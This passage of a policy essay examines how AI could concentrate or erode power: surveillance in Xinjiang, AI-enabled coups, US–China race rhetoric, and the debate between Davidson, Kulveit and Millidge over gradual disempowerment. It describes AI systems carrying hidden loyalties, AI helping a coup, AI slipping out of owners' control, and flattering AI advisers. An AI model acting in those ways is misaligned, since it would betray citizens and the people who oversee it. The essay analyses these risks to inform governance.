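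According to Chinese government documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published later that year, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to what the government calls education and training centres and criminally detained another 706.

China's government said that it was fighting terrorism and extremism, and attacks had killed dozens of people in 2014. But detaining two-thirds of the people a computer picks out in a week goes far beyond finding the people behind such attacks. No Chinese court is known to have restrained the programme, and in October 2018 the regional legislature revised its rules to authorize the centres. The US government put several of the surveillance companies on a trade blacklist in 2019, and in 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions might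 amount to crimes against humanity.

The system weakened two checks on police power. Police cannot normally watch everyone, which gives people some protection, and a local officer who knows a family may decide to leave them alone. The app made such leniency riskier for officers, because it let superiors assign them tasks and score how well they carried them out.

It did not replace the officers, though. Xinjiang recruited large numbers of police in the same years, and people entered much of the data by hand. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 for some 16 million people. The same ratio would mean about 140,000 staff in Xinjiang, which the Chinese state could probably manage without AI. For the whole of China it would mean nearly eight million, all of whom the government would have to pay and trust. AI is more likely to be decisive if a government wants to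 watch a whole country as closely as China watched Xinjiang.

(Bermeo's term doesn't strictly apply here, since China's leaders did not win a free election. They were removing protections from people who had never been able to vote them out.)

### Seizing power outright

A government that no longer needs human soldiers is also easier to capture. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April 2025 by the research organization Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider how a small group could use AI to take power illegally and quickly. Past coups needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, or at least their inaction. Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which advanced AI could make this unnecessary:

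- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him alone.
- Someone who helps to build an AI system could give it a hidden loyalty, which it would keep when an army or a ministry later put it to use.
- A few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

The second and third are open to the head of an AI company as well as to a president. A company head would not need his own army if the national army ran on his company's software.

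Such a coup differs from gradual disempowerment because somebody plans it, and from executive aggrandizement because it breaks the law openly. But the slower processes could make a coup easier. Each purchase of an obedient system may be legal and sensible, but together the purchases may leave nobody in a position to refuse a leader's illegal order.

In the dispute over Claude, Katsas worries that a developer might build unwelcome behaviour into a military system. This is a mild version of the hidden loyalty that Davidson and his co-authors describe, and a government is right to guard against it. However, Davidson and his co-authors also want AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, and a commander may call a system unreliable because it can refuse. The phrase "all lawful uses" doesn't settle this, because the department would be judging the legality of its own orders. It would be better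 for legislators to decide in advance what a military AI must refuse, so that neither the supplier nor the commander could change the list alone.

### Which measures had a foreign rival

Governments often reply that rivalry forces them to automate, and for some weapons this is plausible. The Pentagon asked to raise the budget of its autonomous warfare group from $225 million to about $55 billion in a single year. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, told senators in May 2026 that he wanted machines that could find mines in the Strait of Hormuz and an interceptor that could hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of launch. Ninety seconds leaves little time for human approval, and a missile interceptor can't be used against protesters.

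Governments could use other autonomous weapons at home as well as abroad, since an armed drone that can recognize an enemy soldier can probably recognize a demonstrator. Rivalry with other countries may explain why a government buys such drones, but it would not explain why a government would refuse rules on where it may use them.

Mass surveillance of Americans is much harder to justify by pointing at China, because a government can search for foreign spies without watching everyone. Punishing Anthropic is harder still to justify that way. A government might want unrestricted software or change suppliers in response to rivals, but forbidding a contractor to use Claude for its payroll did nothing to counter any foreign army. Former security officials, including former CIA director Leon Panetta, have told the appeals court that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI (Foretek,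 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

A foreign rival doesn't explain the dismissal of inspectors general either. Saving money doesn't require dismissing them, since they look for waste. The layoffs as a whole are more ambiguous, because a government may sincerely want to save money, and Kulveit and colleagues would count that as efficiency.

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared Chinese local governments' purchases of facial-recognition AI with records of protests. They found that governments bought more after local unrest, and that the purchases reduced later unrest. All of China faces the same foreign rivals, so that rivalry cannot easily explain why one city buys more cameras than another just after a protest.

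The economists also found that companies with these contracts later developed more software for both commercial customers and the police. Domestic surveillance may therefore help a country compete abroad, even if officials bought the cameras only to prevent protests. A government could defend the surveillance as industrial policy, but it could support its AI companies just as well by buying hospital software.

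A government that feared only its foreign rivals could accept strict limits on watching its own citizens, because those limits would barely weaken it abroad. The Senate committee's draft is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' bills were. The draft came largely from two senior Democrats, so it is weak evidence of the administration's motives, but its rules are loosest on domestic surveillance, which foreign competition does the least to justify.

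## How choice and competition produce each other, and who keeps power

Competition limits what the people in charge can choose, but they also influence how much competition there is. An executive can lobby for a race and later be unable to leave it. Evidence that competition shaped a decision is therefore not in itself evidence against deliberate choice, or the reverse.

### Leaving competition alone

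People can gain power by declining to stop a process they did not start, and Davidson thinks elites might do this with AI. He points out that the result would resemble a power grab, although nobody would need to break a law.

Whether this makes them aggrandizers depends on what they could have done. Suppose a minister can block a merger that will leave one company in control of a market, but lets it through because she expects the company to reward her party. She is about as much an aggrandizer as if she had arranged the merger herself. But many people do nothing because they don't know what would work, so inaction is weak evidence of motive unless a remedy was available to them.

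A better sign would be an owner who objects to competition only when it hurts him. If he asks the government for tariffs and rescue loans but calls automation unstoppable when his employees complain, he evidently knows that governments can restrain markets.

### Talking a race into existence

People can also create the pressure they later cite as an excuse. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) describes how technology executives have used the threat of China since 2017. That year, according to a New Yorker report it cites, Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies like facial recognition would let Chinese companies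 get ahead. OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and bring it into every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules on training data.

China's main plan for AI is mostly about spreading AI through existing industries, and it does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The heads of several Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI, but they have much less money than their American competitors. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

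Talk of an AI race between the US and China could help create one. If American officials announce that they are racing for dominance, Chinese officials who want safety rules will find it harder to argue for them. China may then speed up, and American executives can cite this as proof that they were right. Evidence that such announcements hinder Chinese advocates of safety rules is limited, but at a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the American plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made it very hard to advocate guardrails in China. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher quoted in Transformer, calls the idea of a race to a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because it might be self-fulfilling.

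One remark at a conference is weak evidence, though, and Chinese companies may be spending less because American export controls have kept advanced chips from them. Some of the people warning about China probably also believe what they say. But even if the race is now real, it doesn't excuse everyone equally. A company founded last year can fairly say that the race was already under way, but an executive who spent years promoting it helped create the pressure they now face.

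### Who ends up in charge

Competition may also determine what kind of person runs an AI company. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that the heads of these companies have come through a process that favours people who believe in the upside of advanced AI. He adds that they are likely to expect enormous personal rewards from continuing to develop it, even if doing so is risky for everyone else. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development. He makes the point in passing and gives no data on executives' beliefs.

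The logic is sound, however, and Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg worked out a version of it in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose that a technology is too dangerous to build, and that 20 groups are each able to build it. Each group judges the danger independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Any group that does so will be acting sincerely, without having been corrupted, while the groups that decided against it will never have started a company.

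Some people who worry about AI get through too. The researchers who founded Anthropic had left OpenAI because its pace alarmed them. Competition seems to favour people who think building AI is right on balance, and someone who is very worried can still think so if she worries more about who else would build it.

A board that dismisses a reckless chief executive will probably recruit the next one from the same pool of candidates. But even if competition explains why an ambitious man got the job, his own aims still help explain what he does with it.

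### Influence without asking

Governments need companies to invest, so business can influence policy even when nobody lobbies. The political scientist Charles Lindblom described this in *The Market as Prison* (1982). When a new law makes investment less attractive, companies cancel projects, people lose their jobs, and voters blame the government. The companies punish the government without meaning to, since each is only turning down a project that no longer looks profitable. In *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule* (1977), the sociologist Fred Block argued that officials try to maintain business confidence without anyone telling them to, because they depend on a healthy economy for tax revenue and public support.

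Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similarly dirty air. East Chicago passed a clean-air law in 1949. Gary, which depended on a single company, U.S. Steel, did not pass one until 1962. For most of that time U.S. Steel hardly took part in the debate. Local politicians seem to have guessed how it would react and avoided the subject.

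Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to come to rely on taxing AI profits, which could put whole countries in Gary's position. Barnett adds that investors are already building data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving, so restraint becomes more expensive each year. He expects society's dependence on AI and the AI companies' influence to reinforce each other. Workers have long had similar power over governments because a general strike also stops production, but they would lose that power if AI replaced them, while investors would keep theirs.

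This kind of power has limits. A company can't move a data centre it has already built, so it can only threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Block thought that governments had much more freedom in wars and deep depressions, when business confidence mattered less. AI developers also make large donations to election campaigns, which would be a waste of money if governments already did whatever the developers wanted.

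### People or structure

Two Marxists, Ralph Miliband and Nicos Poulantzas, argued about a similar problem in the *New Left Review* from 1969. They agreed that the state in capitalist countries serves the owners of capital but disagreed about why. In *The State in Capitalist Society* (1969), Miliband had shown that senior officials and judges tended to come from the same families, schools and social circles as business leaders. Poulantzas replied that the state would serve capital whoever worked there, because of its place in the system, and that these connections were an effect and not the cause. Miliband thought this went much too far, since it implied that whether constitutional democrats or fascists were in charge made no difference.

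The Biden and Trump administrations allow a rough comparison of American AI policy under officials with different ties to the industry. Several of the officials behind Biden's chip export controls had worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close links to Anthropic. Trump brought in Sriram Krishnan from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Michael Kratsios from the AI company Scale AI. (Transformer, which reported these connections, is mainly funded by the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving.) Policy changed along with the people. Biden's officials tried to slow China by denying it advanced chips, while Trump's officials put more weight on getting the world to use American technology. Trump also revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

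Both administrations nevertheless described AI as a race with China. Miliband would be right that it mattered who held office, because the two administrations chose very different ways to race. Poulantzas could answer that nobody in either government seriously considered not racing. But lobbying could explain that instead of his theory, since some of the same companies lobbied both administrations.

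Steven Lukes discussed this quarrel in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). He argued that when we say someone exercised power, we assume they could have acted differently, and so we hold them at least partly responsible for the result. If the structure of society fixed what officials did, it would be a mistake to speak of their power. Lukes drew on the sociologist C. Wright Mills, who had distinguished power from fate. For Mills, an event was fate if no group was small enough to identify, strong enough to decide the outcome, and well enough placed to foresee it.

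By that standard, when a thousand insurers each replace a few claims assessors, the result is close to fate. It is easier to hold responsible the four heads of AI developers who agreed in September 2026, to varying degrees, that the industry was moving too fast. They are few enough to identify and have described the dangers themselves, but it is less clear that they are powerful enough, even together, to decide what happens.

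### If someone else would have done it

Executives often defend a decision by saying that whoever replaced them would have done the same. If they are right, their choice explains less than it seems to. Pettit and another philosopher, Frank Jackson, give the example of a sealed flask that cracks when the water inside it boils. One molecule hit the glass hard enough to break it, but if that one had missed, another would soon have broken it. The temperature of the water therefore better explains why the flask cracked. Similarly, if an executive is easy to replace, her decision may explain when her company automated, but competition explains why it automated at all.

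We can still blame an executive for a choice that someone else would have made in their place. Bernard Williams gives a similar case in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George, an unemployed chemist, opposes chemical and biological weapons. A colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that develops them, and says that if George refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more eagerly. Many people think George may still refuse, because it matters what he himself does as well as what happens. And if a scientist without George's objections took the job for the money, we would hardly excuse him because another applicant was waiting.

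Kulveit helped write the argument that humanity could lose power without anyone intending it. That argument doesn't rule out that some people act badly, and he is willing to criticize individuals. He called Mechanize's claim that nobody can prevent full automation an example of the thinking that results when "smart people do evil things" and look for justifications. He also objected that the claim "completely denies agency".

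Conversely, a person's choice can explain an outcome for which they are not to blame. Suppose a supplier fakes an AI system's test results so skilfully that no reasonable person would notice, and an official then approves the system for a ministry. If every other candidate for her job distrusted AI and would have refused, her approval explains why the ministry has the system, but she is not to blame.

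Replacement is also rarely certain or immediate. If a chief executive refuses to release a dangerous model, her board may take six months to replace her, and there may be a one in five chance that her successor refuses too. Her refusal would still delay the release by six months and create some chance of a better outcome.

The heads of AI developers often combine this defence with another, that the world is safer because they are the ones building AI. If the second claim is true, they are hard to replace in what matters most, how carefully AI is built, and they should answer for how careful they are. The first defence also doesn't work for a whole industry. If there are ten developers, each can truthfully say that the other nine would carry on without it, but nobody would be left to carry on if all ten stopped. So each may have a decent excuse for not stopping alone, but a much worse one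 for not trying to get the others to stop too.

### Would the winners keep their power?

Davidson doubts that the people at the top would lose power to their own AI systems, partly because those people would own most of the capital. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital. Even if they did earn wages, developers could keep copying them until their pay barely covered the computing power they ran on, leaving them little to save. Governments could tax whatever was left.

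His other argument is that leaders could cooperate because they would face one another repeatedly. Suppose two leaders each gain 3 a year if both hold back, and 1 if both race. If only one races, that leader gets 5 that year, but the other then races in every later year. Racing first therefore gains 2 that year and loses 2 in every year after. Cooperation can last if each leader values next year's gains at least half as much as this year's.

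This only works if the victim of cheating can respond. If one year's head start put the cheater ahead for good, she would get 5 every year instead of 3, and no threat of later punishment would deter her. The leaders would also need to detect cheating. Davidson himself points out that this could be very hard, because one country's AI might have to inspect the training data and code of a rival's AI to check that it will keep a promise, and neither country may want to allow that.

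Davidson's argument also relies on truthful AI advisers to warn leaders of what is coming. His critics replied that leaders often appoint bad advisers and ignore good ones. Davidson accepts that companies might sell flattering AI because customers prefer it, and might even come to believe their own flattery. But he thinks AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and that this honesty may well extend to other subjects.

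### Why owners might lose anyway

Beren Millidge argues the opposite in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024). Before the Industrial Revolution, landowning aristocrats held most of the capital and controlled politics. They should have been well placed to finance factories and railways, yet within a century or two they had lost most of their relative power, in many countries peacefully. Millidge thinks this happened largely because the best returns came from new kinds of capital that landowners did not understand, and because many industrialists could start with one small loan and grow by reinvesting their profits.

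His most general argument is arithmetical. If the original owners lose 1% of their share of the economy to newcomers in each round of investment, they will own less than half after 69 rounds, or after seven if they lose 10% each time. Faster growth makes the rounds shorter. The owners could still become much richer, because a shrinking share of a rapidly growing economy can be worth more each year.

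But this calculation assumes that people get back none of the share they lose. If in each round people lose 1% of their share but receive 5% of the AI systems' share through a tax, the human share stops falling at five-sixths. Both Davidson's confidence in taxation and Kulveit and colleagues' warning about relying on the state for people's income therefore matter.

The aristocrats also lost their position to other people. For humanity to lose in the same way, AI systems would have to own things, or at least control them, and Davidson sees no reason competition would require this. A person could let an AI run his business without supervision and still keep the profits. Millidge partly agrees, since he sees little direct economic incentive to build AI that works for itself. He thinks such AI is more likely to arise by mistake, through the actions of hostile people, or as companies gradually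 give their systems more autonomy.

If AI systems own nothing, inequality between people may become permanent. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses an essay that argues this. Once AI does all the work and gives everyone equally good investment advice, everyone's savings will grow at the same rate. Someone a thousand times richer than his neighbour would still be a thousand times richer a century later. In practice the rich may do even better, because they can often invest in private companies closed to everyone else.

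### Owning without controlling

A person can own something and have no real control over it. Millidge thinks that investors already have little power over the managers of the companies they own, and would have even less over AI managers that think faster and know more. In a reply to Davidson, Kulveit gives the example of Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. It descends from bodies that collected customs for medieval kings, who had a lot of say in the taxes and could spend the money. It still collects taxes in the king's name, but he no longer controls the taxes or how the money is spent.

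Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne. These events make the history look more like a takeover than a gradual process, but they aren't very reassuring for today's leaders, because the kings saw what was happening, tried to stop it, and lost.

Davidson and Kulveit disagree most deeply about whom AI systems would obey. Davidson imagines AI that serves particular people, who would notice if they were losing control and change its instructions. Kulveit expects AI in large institutions to serve the institution. He doubts that a few dozen people control a state or a large corporation even now, and thinks the person nominally in charge is often more like the institution's servant. If a government's AI systems served the state, its leaders might end up approving decisions they did not make.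 If the systems served the president personally, the country would be turning from a republic into a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist.

On this view, a leader who wants to be sure of keeping power has to become an aggrandizer and make the state's AI loyal to himself. Davidson asks why leaders who saw their power slipping would not do that. They might well try, which is a good reason to think that power concentration is the more likely result where leaders face weak checks. Where courts and legislatures are strong enough to stop them, Kulveit's worry about a state that nobody controls becomes more serious.

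Even if the winners eventually lost control, it might happen too late to deter them. Millidge expects the transition to take many decades or even centuries. In one reply to Davidson, a hypothetical leader accepts a hundred years of wealth and power knowing that AI will take over his domain afterwards. That bargain would be reckless, but it might be quite attractive to a selfish person.

### Which remedy fits

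| How choice and competition combine | Would checks on particular leaders help? | Would a rule binding all rivals help? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders let competition run because it suits them | Yes, if voters or courts can make them act | Yes, but the same leaders may have to pass it |
| Leaders talk up a race | Yes, especially before rivals react | Yes, once the race is real |
| Competition selects leaders who want to build | A little, since successors would be similar | Yes |
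| Governments depend on investment | A little | Yes, if it covers the places investors might move to |

If Davidson is right, the most urgent task is to stop a few people from gaining control that nobody can take back. Rules that bind all rivals are not enough and could make that outcome more likely. The cooperation he expects to save the leaders from their machines would be an agreement among those leaders, and it could protect them from everyone else as well. To protect ordinary people's incomes, he suggests that the state tax AI, give everyone a share to invest, and let them spend only the returns. Their income would then not depend on a new government decision every year, although it would still depend on the government respecting their property.

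If Kulveit and Millidge are right, checks on particular leaders will not be enough, because the pressure would remain after those leaders left. Millidge wants to prevent populations of AIs that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves without people, but would still allow AI that does short tasks under human control. Barnett describes a more demanding system, in which governments would ban training AI models with more than a set amount of computing power, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and let other countries verify that they had done so. He thinks lasting restraint has to include rival countries.

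A government that could monitor every large data centre would have great power over the companies that use them. A leader seeking more power could use this to favour his allies. Rules that bind all rivals therefore need checks on whoever enforces them, and the inspectors should answer to courts or to several governments rather than to one president. Checks on companies also need common rules, because otherwise the most restrained company may lose its customers to the least restrained.

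How quickly governments should act is less clear. Davidson thinks that a gradual danger leaves time to learn and respond, so most of the work on it can wait. Barnett replies, in effect, that nobody knows where the point of no return is, and that we may recognize it only after passing it. He classes the political influence of AI companies as reversible, society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, and the discovery of more efficient ways to train AI as almost impossible to reverse. If that is roughly right, governments can safely wait a while to curb the companies' influence only if they limit dependence and training advances in the meantime, and the companies will be using their influence to prevent those limits.
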